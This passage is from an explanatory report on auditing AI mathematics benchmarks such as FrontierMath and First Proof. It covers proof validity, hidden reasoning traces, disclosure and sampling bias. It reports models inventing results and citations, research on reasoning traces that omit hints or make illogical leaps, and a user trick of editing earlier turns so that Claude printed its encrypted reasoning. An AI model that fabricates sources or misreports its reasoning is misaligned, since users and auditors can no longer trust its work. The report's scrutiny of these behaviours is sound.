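Epoch AI also posed a harder problem from the same olympiad, about how many different values f(r) + f(−r) can take when f satisfies a certain equation. The answer is 2. In nine of ten trials, Deep Think answered 1. In the tenth, it found an example with two values but relied on a fabricated result to argue that there could not be more. Across the two problems, none of its five correct answers had a valid proof. Epoch AI chose these problems because other models' performance on them had been studied extensively. One mainly tests creativity and the other intricate proofs. The lack of valid proofs is not typical of the model, which scored 61% on the 2025 IMO in Google's own evaluation.

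### Grade-school problems with a program as the grader

Checking by hand limits most of these studies to a few dozen correct answers. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (September 2026), Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues avoided this limit by using computer-generated word problems. The generator records which quantities depend on which, so a program can check every step. The researchers trained small models, about the size of GPT-2, on correct solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

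| Operations needed | Correct answers | Of these, with a valid solution | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 4,027 | 99.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 3,154 | 92.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 1,626 | 68.4% |

The rate fell as the problems grew longer than those in training, although the model had never seen an invalid solution. At the greatest length, more than half of the invalid solutions had correct arithmetic and looked sound until someone compared them with the problem.

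The program is stricter than a mathematician would be. In the paper's example, each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees, and both numbers are 21. The program would reject a solution that used the number of manatees in place of the number of glands, but a human reader might accept it, since the problem sets the two equal. Of the 750 invalid solutions at 23 operations, 352 failed because the program could not parse them. All answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, so a faulty calculation can easily produce the right one.

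A model can score highly without producing valid solutions. In a further experiment, Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on solutions whose opening sentences, about a fifth of the text, were scrambled. It answered 98.5% of the 15-operation problems correctly, but none of its solutions were valid. They warn against extrapolating from such small models to leading ones.

For leading models of 2026, the physics audit of Humanity's Last Exam gives a far higher rate, 152 of 154, under a looser standard.

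### Research problems that demand a proof

IMProofBench comes closer to FrontierMath's level, with 39 problems that research mathematicians wrote in their own fields. Each problem requires a full proof, and most have follow-up questions with short answers. Each problem's author graded the proofs from 0 to 3 without knowing which model wrote them. GPT-5 gave complete solutions to 22% of the problems and answered 42% of the follow-up questions correctly. Grok 4 answered more of the follow-up questions correctly (52%) but completely solved slightly fewer problems (19%).

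Dividing the first figure by the second gives a rough upper limit on the validity rate, because at best every complete proof went with a correct answer. The limit is about 52% for GPT-5 and 37% for Grok 4. It is rough because the follow-up questions are separate tasks and not every problem has them. Grok 4's figure also partly reflects that it often gave only a final answer, despite repeated instructions to supply a proof.

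Schmitt and colleagues found that a flawed solution typically contained just one unjustified assumption or false claim, often presented as a "well-known result". Different models sometimes made the same mistake, so agreement between models is weak evidence that a step is true.

The second round of First Proof, in June 2026, used much stronger models and closer refereeing than the first. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten research problems whose solutions had never been made public and gave them to GPT-5.5 Pro and three academic systems built on commercial models. Two or three specialists refereed each solution without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Any mathematical error had to be so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction.

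Of 39 solutions, 17 passed, five of them as essentially flawless. The best system, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, passed on six problems. A technical failure kept it from submitting a seventh solution, which the editors think would plausibly have passed. GPT-5.5 Pro and the system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) passed on five each. Princeton's system, which had technical faults, passed on one. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) gives the best result as six or seven and GPT-5.5 Pro's as four to five, because some solutions were borderline.

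Four of the ten problems are yes-or-no questions, so they can also be graded on the answer alone. The editors did not do this. The counts below are based on their summaries of the referees' reports.

| Problem | Correct answer | Solutions with that answer | Of these, passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, computability theory | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 5, stochastic equations | yes | at least 2 | 1 |
| 7, combinatorial topology | no | 4 | 4 |
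| 8, matroids | yes | apparently 3 | 0 |

At least 12 solutions had the right answer, and eight of those (about two thirds) had proofs that passed grading. If two incomplete solutions to Problem 5 also count as right answers, the rate is 8 of 14, or 57%. The rate varies by problem, from 100% on Problem 7 to zero on Problem 8. GPT-5.5 Pro seems to have answered all four questions correctly and proved two. The sample is tiny and the systems share base models, but the problems come from research mathematics and the models are recent.

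Some research questions, such as Problem 3, can't be graded by checking the answer because the full answer isn't known. The problem takes non-negative weights that add up to 1 and includes each one independently with probability p. It asks for which p the included weights total at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. Three equal weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2, and two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1. This leaves the range from 0 to 1/3, together with 1/2 and 1. The problem's authors suspect that the whole range works, but they have proved it only up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They think the rest may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

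GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA system both submitted proofs for the full range. Both proofs relied on lemmas that are not in the sources they cite, and the referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA system's lemmas. The systems' answer is suspected to be correct, but nobody can yet prove it.

Such gaps were common. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the solutions often handled routine steps meticulously and hurried over the hardest ones. Srivastava, one of the editors, told the news service of Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences that citations were abundant for the routine steps. On Problem 4, GPT-5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by the problem's author for a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the paper contains no such theorem.

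Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting, without proper credit, a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem. The referees accepted the mathematics, but these solutions would count as recalled. By contrast, the best system's solution to Problem 5 used a new approach that impressed the referees.

### Proofs checked in Lean

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, replaces graders' judgement with a program that checks proofs. It uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, each stated in Lean. A model has to prove the conjecture or its negation. The program compares the submitted statement with the original, rejects any extra assumption, including the placeholder that Lean users put where a proof is missing, and replays the whole proof.

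A heuristic solution can't pass this test, so every accepted solution is valid. For example, the Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so a random guess among the three would pass an answer check a third of the time. Here the problem is instead split into three conjectures, one for each value.

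At launch, each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures (3%), and four other models resolved none. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anyone and with any budget. Many of those solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

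The low scores at launch mostly reflect the difficulty of the problems, which Bloom chose as the most interesting and apparently hardest open Erdős problems. The scores may also understate what the models could do, because a model can find a correct argument and then run out of budget while formalising it.

### Why the rates do not carry over to FrontierMath

A validity rate depends on the problems as much as on the model. Let v be the share of all solutions that are valid, and let g be the chance that an invalid solution still reaches the correct answer. If valid solutions always have correct answers, then

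validity rate = v / (v + (1 − v)g)

The smallest counts for o3-mini on the olympiad problems were 29 solutions, two of them valid. Of the 27 invalid solutions, 12 reached the right answer, so g, the share of invalid solutions with a correct answer, was about 44%. If g had been only 1%, the limit on guessing that FrontierMath's problem writers were supposed to meet, the expected number of correct answers without a valid proof would have been 0.27 instead of 12. The validity rate would then have been 2/2.27, or 88%, even though the model was no better at proving anything.

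By this reasoning, the olympiad rates underestimate the rate for FrontierMath. So do the snail result and the First Proof rate, where a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. But the 1% limit does little to guard against formulas fitted to computed cases. If such formulas gave the right answer in 10% of the invalid attempts, the rate in the example would fall from 88% to 43%.

The 2025 rates are also too low for today's systems because the models tested were older. But rates from tests that demand proofs are likely to be too high for FrontierMath solutions. First Proof told GPT-5.5 Pro to write a complete and rigorous proof and not to stop until it had one, whereas FrontierMath gives no credit for the explanation. A model that can prove its answer may therefore not work out the proof, or may leave it out of its write-up.

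The physics readers tolerated unproved claims, so their 99% is too high for an audit that looks for rigorous solutions. First Proof's minor revisions may also make its rate too high, though by less. The program that checked the grade-school problems was stricter than a mathematician, so its rates are on the low side.

First Proof's results have another downward bias, because its editors kept only problems that several leading models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. GPT-5.5 Pro, the base model for two of the three academic systems, was not among those models, but all three systems used at least one model from the same families.

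## How far does hidden or summarized reasoning limit an audit?

A mathematician who finds a complete, correct proof in a record of a solution can call the solution rigorous, even if the record has gaps. "Heuristic" and "guessed" are harder to defend because they mean that a proof or a supporting argument is missing, and a mathematician can't be sure of that from an incomplete record. People who have read FrontierMath solutions since OpenAI shared o3-mini's raw traces seem to have worked mostly from records with large gaps.

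### What each record can support

The table gives the labels that a careful reader could defend from each record on its own.

| Record | Rigorous | Heuristic | Guessed | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw trace | Yes, if the whole argument is there | Yes, if the model never returns to prove the doubtful step | Usually | If the model names a source |
| Summarized reasoning | Rarely, since most steps are gone | Only if the summary mentions the unproved step | No | If the summary mentions a source |
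| Write-up | Yes, for the argument as written | Only for the argument as written | No | If the model cites a source |
| Tool log | Only if the code covers every case and someone can prove that it does | Suggestive, but the model may have proved the formula elsewhere | No | If a search returned the decisive step |

In the last column, each record can support "recalled" but none can rule it out, because a model can remember a theorem without naming it anywhere.

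A polished write-up can conceal a guess. Suppose a model is asked how many regions a circle is divided into when lines join every pair of five points on it. The model sees that one to four points give 1, 2, 4 and 8 regions, guesses 16 by doubling, and only then writes a proof. The proof counts 10 corners (the five points and five crossings) and 25 edges (five arcs and 20 pieces of line), so Euler's formula gives 25 − 10 + 1 = 16 regions. This proof is complete and deserves the label "rigorous". But the reader can't tell that the model first got 16 from a rule that fails for six points, and may overestimate how well it will do on the next problem.

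Hidden reasoning limits an audit more when the later explanation has a gap. Deep Think sometimes found the stack-sorting formula by extrapolating from small cases and sometimes cited the literature for it. If it had extrapolated the formula and then cited Defant without mentioning the extrapolation, a reader of the write-up would have thought it had recalled a theorem.

An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and read a terse write-up as a guess when the model had a proof. In its raw trace, a model might prove that the error in the Fibonacci approximation is always below 1/2, then tell the user only that the tenth number is φ¹⁰/√5 rounded to 55. A strict reader would call that answer heuristic. FrontierMath's rules do little to prevent this. Epoch AI asks for an explanation but doesn't score it, and tells the model to leave all comments out of the code it submits, so the scored code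 contains no reasoning in words.

Measuring how often either mistake happens would require comparing write-ups with raw traces of the same solutions. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for FrontierMath.

Summaries of reasoning vary a lot in what they preserve. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, includes a sample summary for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. It gives the whole calculation, the three divisions of Euclid's algorithm that lead to 21. The sample in OpenAI's guide is for the capital of France, and it describes Paris as a well-known fact, which is decent evidence that the model recalled the answer. Neither question needs much thought, but on FrontierMath a model can use up to a million tokens, and a readable summary of a very long trace has to omit nearly all of it.

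Anthropic writes that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but they may not show whether an idea was proved or assumed. For example, "Derives a formula for the general case" would fairly summarize either a proof or a pattern fitted to five values.

### What the developers show, and why they withhold the rest

As of late 2026, none of the three largest American developers gives ordinary customers the raw reasoning traces of its current models. All three offer summaries through their APIs, but customers have to request them for newer models.

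On Anthropic's newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the API returns reasoning text only if the customer asks for it, and that text is a summary written by a different model. Anthropic also sends the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer can return with the next message but can't read. On several models, asking for the internal reasoning in the reply may lead to a refusal. An auditor should therefore ask for a proof rather than a transcript of the model's reasoning.

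OpenAI also returns a summary only on request, and some customers must first verify their organisation. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, apparently from OpenAI staff, says that o3 and o3-pro are known to sometimes omit the summary even when it is requested, particularly when the request includes tools. FrontierMath runs normally include a Python tool, so an auditor of o3 could have lost summaries for the runs being audited. The reply adds that OpenAI had improved the summaries for GPT-5 models.

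Google provides "thought summaries" of Gemini's reasoning only if the customer turns them on. In its guide, Google recommends reading them to see how Gemini reached a conclusion, but gives no reason for withholding the full text.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the company encrypts Claude's reasoning to prevent distillation, the training of another model on a stronger model's output. A model trained this way can gain the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards against misuse. Some users had found that they could get around the encryption by editing earlier parts of a conversation, which led Claude to decrypt its reasoning and print it. For newer models, the API now checks whether anyone has changed that earlier text. OpenAI also cites distillation as a reason for deleting stored reasoning when a customer switches to another organisation or to a different family of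 models. It doesn't explicitly give this as its reason for hiding raw traces, though the same concern would apply.

The concern about competitors is plausible, but it conflicts directly with auditing, because a long, correct trace on a hard mathematics problem is valuable to auditors and competitors for much the same reason.

All three companies charge for hidden reasoning tokens and report how many were used, so customers can at least learn how much they aren't seeing. For example, a model might use 80,000 tokens of reasoning and show a summary of only 800. But a high count doesn't rule out a guess, since a model can use many tokens on failed attempts and then guess a number.

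These terms apply to ordinary customers, and an outside evaluator may get better ones. OpenAI, for example, released the o3-mini traces to Epoch AI. Anthropic's earlier guide, *Extended thinking*, noted that Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning, and that customers who needed the same for Claude 4 models could, in rare cases, contact the sales team. The current guide states that no display setting returns the raw text. It does not mention contacting the sales team.

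### Deep Think's "thought block"

Google commissioned Epoch AI's evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, but the evaluators still had to use the consumer app because the model had no API. Four Epoch AI employees entered all 350 FrontierMath problems by hand over several days. They saved each reply and its answer code, and took a screenshot each time to show that the right mode was on. A colleague checked the screenshots. The saved records document the model's answers but include none of its raw reasoning trace.

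There was apparently no tool log either, although the model could run code and search the web inside the app. One of the olympiad problems that Epoch AI posed uses the word "aquaesulian", which was invented for the 2024 contest, so a web search for the word would almost certainly have found the problem. Without a log to check, Epoch AI inferred that Deep Think had not searched, since it failed to solve the problem in ten attempts.

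In some replies to the same problem, Deep Think mentioned "the thought process" and "the thought block", apparently meaning its hidden reasoning. Epoch AI may well be right that the model noticed a gap only while writing up its argument. It is also possible that the model described a full argument that its hidden text never contained. An auditor who sees only the reply can't tell which happened, but the mark here is the same either way because the written proof is incomplete.

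### Ten summaries for 372 problems

In October 2026 OpenAI published papers with results from an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI released its prompts for only ten of the results, along with compressed accounts of the model's attempts at those ten. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI called these accounts "reasoning traces". OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, more accurately describes them as summaries of the model's reasoning.

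The wording matters because a reader who believes a document is a raw trace may treat an omission as evidence. If a raw trace contains no proof of a lemma, the model probably never wrote one before its reply, but a summary may leave out a proof that the model did write.

Ten out of 372 is under 3%, and if OpenAI picked the ten, they may not resemble the others. The model attempted about 4,000 problems in all, so the summaries show very little about how it behaves when it fails.

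The missing traces are less serious here than on FrontierMath because these are proofs rather than short answers, and a specialist can check a paper line by line. According to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the results also had a complete Lean proof, although four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Neither a paper nor a Lean proof can establish whether the model worked out the decisive step or remembered it.

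An earlier OpenAI release, in August 2026, covered ten problems and came with a different kind of account. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) describes it as a document in which a model "reconstructs how the proof came together" from traces that OpenAI did not publish. He considered this a decent level of transparency but wanted to see the prompts. For an audit, such a reconstruction is best treated as another write-up, because the reader can't check it against the traces.

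Mathematicians have complained about disclosure more generally. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* criticises results that companies announce in press releases or blog posts without the information needed to evaluate them scientifically. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence at the Institute for Advanced Study, which OpenAI consulted about its October release, goes further in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use.

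### Does a raw trace show how the model found the answer?

Even a full reasoning trace is text that a model generates, and it may not mention everything the answer depends on.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested two models whose traces they could read in full, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its trace 25% of the time on average, and R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models mentioned it less often on the harder of two question sets.

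A remembered answer is something like a hint from training. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 correct answers came from memory, and it acknowledged this 25% of the time, the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints. The auditor would find only five of the 20. The 25% rate can't be applied directly to FrontierMath, because a hint in a prompt differs from a half-remembered theorem. But the experiment gives a good reason not to treat the absence of a source in a trace as evidence of original work.

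In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary questions with no planted hints. They asked whether one thing was, say, larger than another, and separately asked the same question with the two swapped. Some models answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a plausible argument for each answer. At least one of those arguments can't have determined the answer. The rate of such contradictory pairs was 13% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on.

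The same paper also examines solutions to problems from the Putnam competition, a contest for undergraduates. This part is closer to an audit. The researchers took solutions with correct final answers, had an AI model go through them step by step, and checked the suspicious steps themselves. In solutions from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Qwen models, they found what they call unfaithful illogical shortcuts, where a model makes an unjustified leap to the right answer and presents it as if it followed logically.

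These shortcuts threaten an audit less than unmentioned hints do, because a competent reader of the trace can see that the step doesn't follow. In the hint experiment, the trace omits the hint's influence on the answer and may still look reasonable.

In a more extreme case, from Puduppully and colleagues' September 2026 study, the small model trained on partly scrambled solutions nearly always reached the right answer but never wrote a valid solution. So the text a model writes on its way to an answer doesn't have to be a sound argument for it. But none of these experiments used research-level mathematics.

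A mathematician can still check a trace as an argument, whatever produced it. If every step follows, the trace proves the answer, even if the model had remembered it from the start. The same standard applies to published proofs, which mathematicians don't reject because the author guessed the theorem before proving it.

The reply holds fully only for the label "rigorous". It holds fairly well for "heuristic" if that label means that the record contains no proof of some step, but less well if the label describes how the model reached its answer. "Guessed" and "recalled" depend most on where the answer actually came from, so unfaithful traces would undermine them most.

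Hard problems may also be easier to audit than these experiments suggest. A model with a hint can answer a multiple-choice question without any reasoning, but it can hardly produce an unfamiliar twelve-digit number that way. Anthropic describes thinking as useful because a model that answers in a single pass has no room for scratch work. If a model carries out a long calculation at all, the calculation probably has to appear in the trace or the tool log. A raw trace is therefore probably a better guide to what a model computed than to what it remembered.

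### Remedies for missing traces

The most direct remedy is an agreement that gives auditors the raw traces in confidence. This worked for o3-mini, at least in that mathematicians could read the model's false starts and corrections. But the auditors depend on the developer's goodwill, and the public has to trust the auditors' account of the traces. If the developer also chose which runs to share, any count based on them would be suspect. A better agreement would cover every run with a correct answer, or a random sample of those runs.

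Auditors don't need an agreement with the developer to see the full reasoning of an open-weight model. Anyone can download DeepSeek R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss models, run them on their own computers and save all the output, including the reasoning. This also suits a private benchmark, because the problems never have to leave the evaluator's machines. However, the results are only weak evidence about other models. If R1 extrapolates half of its formulas from small cases, for example, GPT-6 Astra may not.

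When a problem is public, evaluators can publish the whole transcript. Epoch AI did so when GPT-5.4 Pro solved an open problem from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement suspected a Clever Hans effect, in which the two people who prompted the model had steered it to the solution. Readers can check the prompts in the transcript. Three models, including GPT-5.4 (xhigh), also solved the problem at least some of the time in Epoch AI's own test set-up, which is strong evidence against the suspicion.

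Epoch AI also publishes some transcripts for FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark of open problems with Lean-checked solutions. The model has no internet connection and can consult only a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022, so a complete log should show which papers it opened. The benchmark page describes a transcript as the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning. If a model's traces are hidden, the transcript presumably includes only the reasoning that the developer's API returns.

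An auditor can easily ask a model how it found a formula, but the model may no longer have access to its earlier reasoning. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not carry reasoning over from one turn of a conversation to the next. Google's API treats each request separately, and earlier thoughts are available only if the user sends back encrypted copies of them. Anthropic explains that, on some of its newest models, the API drops the reasoning without an error message if an auditor continues a transcript from someone else's unlinked account. In any of these situations, the model can only give a plausible account of where the formula came from, based on its own write-up.

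An auditor can more usefully ask for something that doesn't depend on the model's memory of its work, such as a proof of the decisive step or the answer to a changed version of the problem. A good proof shows that the answer is right and that the model can now justify it, but not that the model had the proof when it first answered. The auditor should therefore record the original solution and the later proof separately.

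The last option is to run the problem again without Python or web search. If the model still succeeds, it didn't need the tools, though it may have remembered the answer. If it fails, the tools may have been essential, or the failure may be chance. On Naskręcki's problem, GPT-5.4 succeeded in one of eleven attempts. If that is its true success rate and removing the tools makes no difference, ten more attempts would still all fail about 39% of the time. An auditor would need dozens of runs on such a problem. Outsiders also can't run this test on an unreleased model, such as the one behind OpenAI's October papers.

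### Who can check the audit?

Even if Epoch AI obtained every raw trace, hired two mathematicians to review each solution and published their verdicts, outsiders would be unable to check nearly all of those verdicts, because publishing a solution would reveal a private problem. Only twelve of FrontierMath's 338 problems are public, and Epoch AI offers a viewer for the logs of runs on those.

The twelve public problems are a poor substitute for the private ones. Epoch AI wrote that the benchmark's privacy prevented it from giving many detailed examples of how Deep Think reasons, so it used the stack-sorting problem instead. Extrapolating from small cases worked on that problem, but Epoch AI notes that real FrontierMath problems are designed to resist this, so the example may make Deep Think's reasoning on the rest look worse than it is.

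Unlike independent mathematicians and rival developers, OpenAI could check an audit of its own models on many of the private problems, because it has those problems' statements and solutions and its models' raw traces. Epoch AI could narrow this gap by letting a second group of mathematicians, under the same confidentiality terms, reread a random sample of solutions and publish how often they agreed with the first group.

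## How much can the reported frequencies tell us?

Nobody has published a count of rigorous and heuristic solutions on FrontierMath, so readers can only estimate the frequencies from the problem authors' comments. GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 run in January 2026 provides the most material. The model gave 15 correct answers, and Epoch AI published comments on five of them. In two of those five, the model used numerical shortcuts that the problem's author had not intended.

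The shortcut rate is 40% if we divide by the five answers with comments and 13% if we divide by all 15. Without good reason, the first figure treats the answers with comments as typical of the rest, and the second assumes that an answer without a comment involved no shortcut.

### Which answers get a comment

An answer gets a published comment only if Epoch AI asks the problem's author about it, the author replies, and Epoch AI publishes the reply. Epoch AI seems to ask mostly about problems that no model had solved before. Four of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers were to such problems, and two of those four have comments. Three of the other 11 apparently do.

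The preference for newly solved problems is clearer with other models. GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI included an author's comment only for the one that was newly solved. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, and Epoch AI described its method only for the one newly solved problem, where the model had apparently found the 2011 preprint.

Newly solved problems may well differ from the rest, but it is hard to say in which direction. A problem that no earlier model had solved may have had no easy shortcut, in which case the first solution is likely to contain real work. Or, as the preprint suggests, the new model may have succeeded because it found a way to avoid that work.

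The reported frequencies also depend on how many times the model attempted each problem. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 at medium effort attempted the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3 in 32 separate runs. It solved about 85 problems in a single run, but 134 at least once. If an audit reads one solution for each problem solved at least once, a problem solved in only one run counts as much as a problem solved in all 32. An audit of a single run would include few of these rare successes. If lucky formulas are more common among them, the two audits would report different frequencies for the same model.

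A missing comment is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI may not have asked for one, the author may not have replied, or the reply may not have been interesting enough to publish. Adamczewski and Bloom make a similar complaint about AI solutions to open problems, which they say fall short of a systematic study. Their own benchmark counts failures as well as successes, but nobody has done the equivalent for authors' comments.

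### Five comments and 15 answers

The five comments still limit the possible share of answers that used shortcuts. If the mathematicians who commented on three of the five problems without mentioning a shortcut would have mentioned any they saw, then two answers used shortcuts, three did not, and ten are unknown. The share is therefore between 2/15 (13%), if none of the ten used a shortcut, and 12/15 (80%), if all ten did.

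In general, if auditors read m of n correct answers and find a feature in k of them, the share for all n lies between

k/n and (k + n − m)/n.

The distance between these limits is the proportion of answers that nobody has read, (n − m)/n. Here it is 10/15, or 67 percentage points. No statistical method can reduce it without an assumption about the unread answers. To bring it below ten points, someone would have to read at least 14 of the 15.

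A reader who knows some statistics might instead calculate a confidence interval for 2 out of 15. The Wilson interval is a common choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 2/15, n = 15 and z = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, this gives about 4% to 38%. (The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), would give a lower limit of −4%, which is impossible.)

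The Wilson interval is much narrower than 13% to 80%, but it leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, the ten unread solutions. It would be appropriate if someone had read all 15 solutions, found exactly two shortcuts, and wanted to estimate how often the model uses them on problems of this kind. The 15 problems would also have to be a random sample. The only uncertainty would then be about other problems of this kind.

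Choosing the five answers at random would have helped little, because five is too few to estimate how many of the 15 used shortcuts. Suppose 12 did. A random five would match the reported result only if it included all three of the others, which happens in 66 of the 3,003 possible selections, or 2.2%. That just excludes 12 at the usual 95% level, but every count from 2 to 11 would remain consistent with the result, giving an interval from 13% to 73%.

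Even the wider range generously assumes that Joel Hass, Ken Ono and Dan Romik would have mentioned any shortcuts they saw, and that Epoch AI would have included those mentions in its paraphrase. Without these assumptions, the upper limit is 100%.

The lower limit is also uncertain. Both reports of shortcuts come from Jay Pantone, whose two problems GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 had already solved. Epoch AI's wording leaves it unclear whether he was describing those earlier solutions or GPT-5.2 Pro's. If he was describing the earlier ones, there is no confirmed shortcut among GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 answers, and the range becomes 0 to 12 out of 15. Because one mathematician made both reports, they may also partly reflect his field or his strictness, so it would be unwise to treat them as two independent observations.

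None of these figures measures the share of heuristic solutions, because a proof can include a numerical shortcut and a solution without one can still depend on an unproved lemma.

### The readers and the funder

The people who commented had written the problems themselves, so they were poorly placed to notice a wrong reference answer. This mattered a great deal in 2026.

According to Epoch AI's statement *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the benchmark's 300 core problems. Epoch AI may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else. An independent group would therefore need OpenAI's consent to audit any model's solutions to the core problems, including those by Google's or Anthropic's models. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems, but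 the statement doesn't say whether the same terms cover them.

Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the launch in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know who was paying, and Epoch AI has since said it should have been more open with them.

This arrangement gives Epoch AI a possible motive to favour flattering comments about OpenAI's models, and outsiders can't see the replies it left out. There is no direct evidence that it has selected comments this way. It printed Ono's complaint about rigor and Pantone's remark about shortcuts, pointed out the preprint itself, and later announced that a large part of the benchmark OpenAI had paid for was faulty. An organisation that wanted to protect its funder would probably have kept at least some of this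 quiet. Milder selection, such as choosing the more enthusiastic of two replies, would be much harder to detect.

### What the held-out problems show about recall

Epoch AI compares how OpenAI's models do on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with how they do on the held-out problems, to check whether the models have memorised the solutions. The table gives the published comparisons. The counts for GPT-5.4 Pro are inferred from percentages, and the p-values come from Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts.

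| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, solutions held out | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the 20 held-out problems, which OpenAI had not seen. This is evidence against memorisation, but the three results are not independent, because the models solved many of the same problems. The most likely explanation is that the held-out problems happen to be easier.

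If they are, the comparison could hide some memorisation, because a model might have solved even fewer of the other 28 without it. Testing a strong model from another developer on both groups would show how much they differ in difficulty, because that model would have had access to neither. Epoch AI's articles on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 don't include this test.

At most five of GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers can have come from the Tier 4 solutions OpenAI had, because the other ten were to problems OpenAI did not have. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the maximum is seven of 18.

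The result on Tiers 1 to 3 is less reassuring, because GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten percentage points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If memorised solutions explained the whole gap, they would account for about 25 of its 123 correct answers in that group. Epoch AI notes that the gap could easily be chance, and a 95% interval for it runs from −4 to 25 points. With only 53 held-out problems, the test can detect nothing smaller than a large effect. Holding out problems is also a weaker safeguard on these tiers, because OpenAI has the statements of the held-out problems and lacks only the solutions.

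All of these comparisons test only for recall of FrontierMath's own solutions. They can't detect a model that takes the decisive step from a published paper, since the paper is equally available for both groups of problems. Recall from published papers is probably more common. In its evaluation of Deep Think, Epoch AI wrote that the techniques a problem needs are often somewhere in the literature, even when the problem's author doesn't realise it.

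Epoch AI's October 2025 article gives some evidence of how much published work helps. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 142 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once in 16 runs, including 14 that no other model had solved in any run. Epoch AI suggests that web search explains those 14, because some problems require adapting obscure results. If so, search was decisive for about a tenth of the problems ChatGPT Agent solved. But ChatGPT Agent differed from the other models in more than its search tool, and the figure leaves out anything a model remembered from training.

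### How many reference answers were wrong

The discussion so far assumes that an answer marked correct is correct. For a long time, FrontierMath's makers had little reason to doubt this. When they released the benchmark, they estimated that 7% of the problems had a fatal ambiguity in the question, a mistake in the answer or a defect in the grading program. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but used 10% as a cautious figure in its calculations.

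In January 2026 Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4. One had a defective grading program, so staff could simply mark the old answers again. In the other, the question itself was wrong, so the old answers were of no use because the models had been working on a different problem from the one the author meant. Epoch AI put the corrected question to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) solved it. If both problems are among GPT-5.2 Pro's 15 correct answers, as seems likely, faulty marking could have removed as many answers from the sample as there were reported shortcuts.

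A much larger revision followed on 11 May 2026, when Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a thorough human review.

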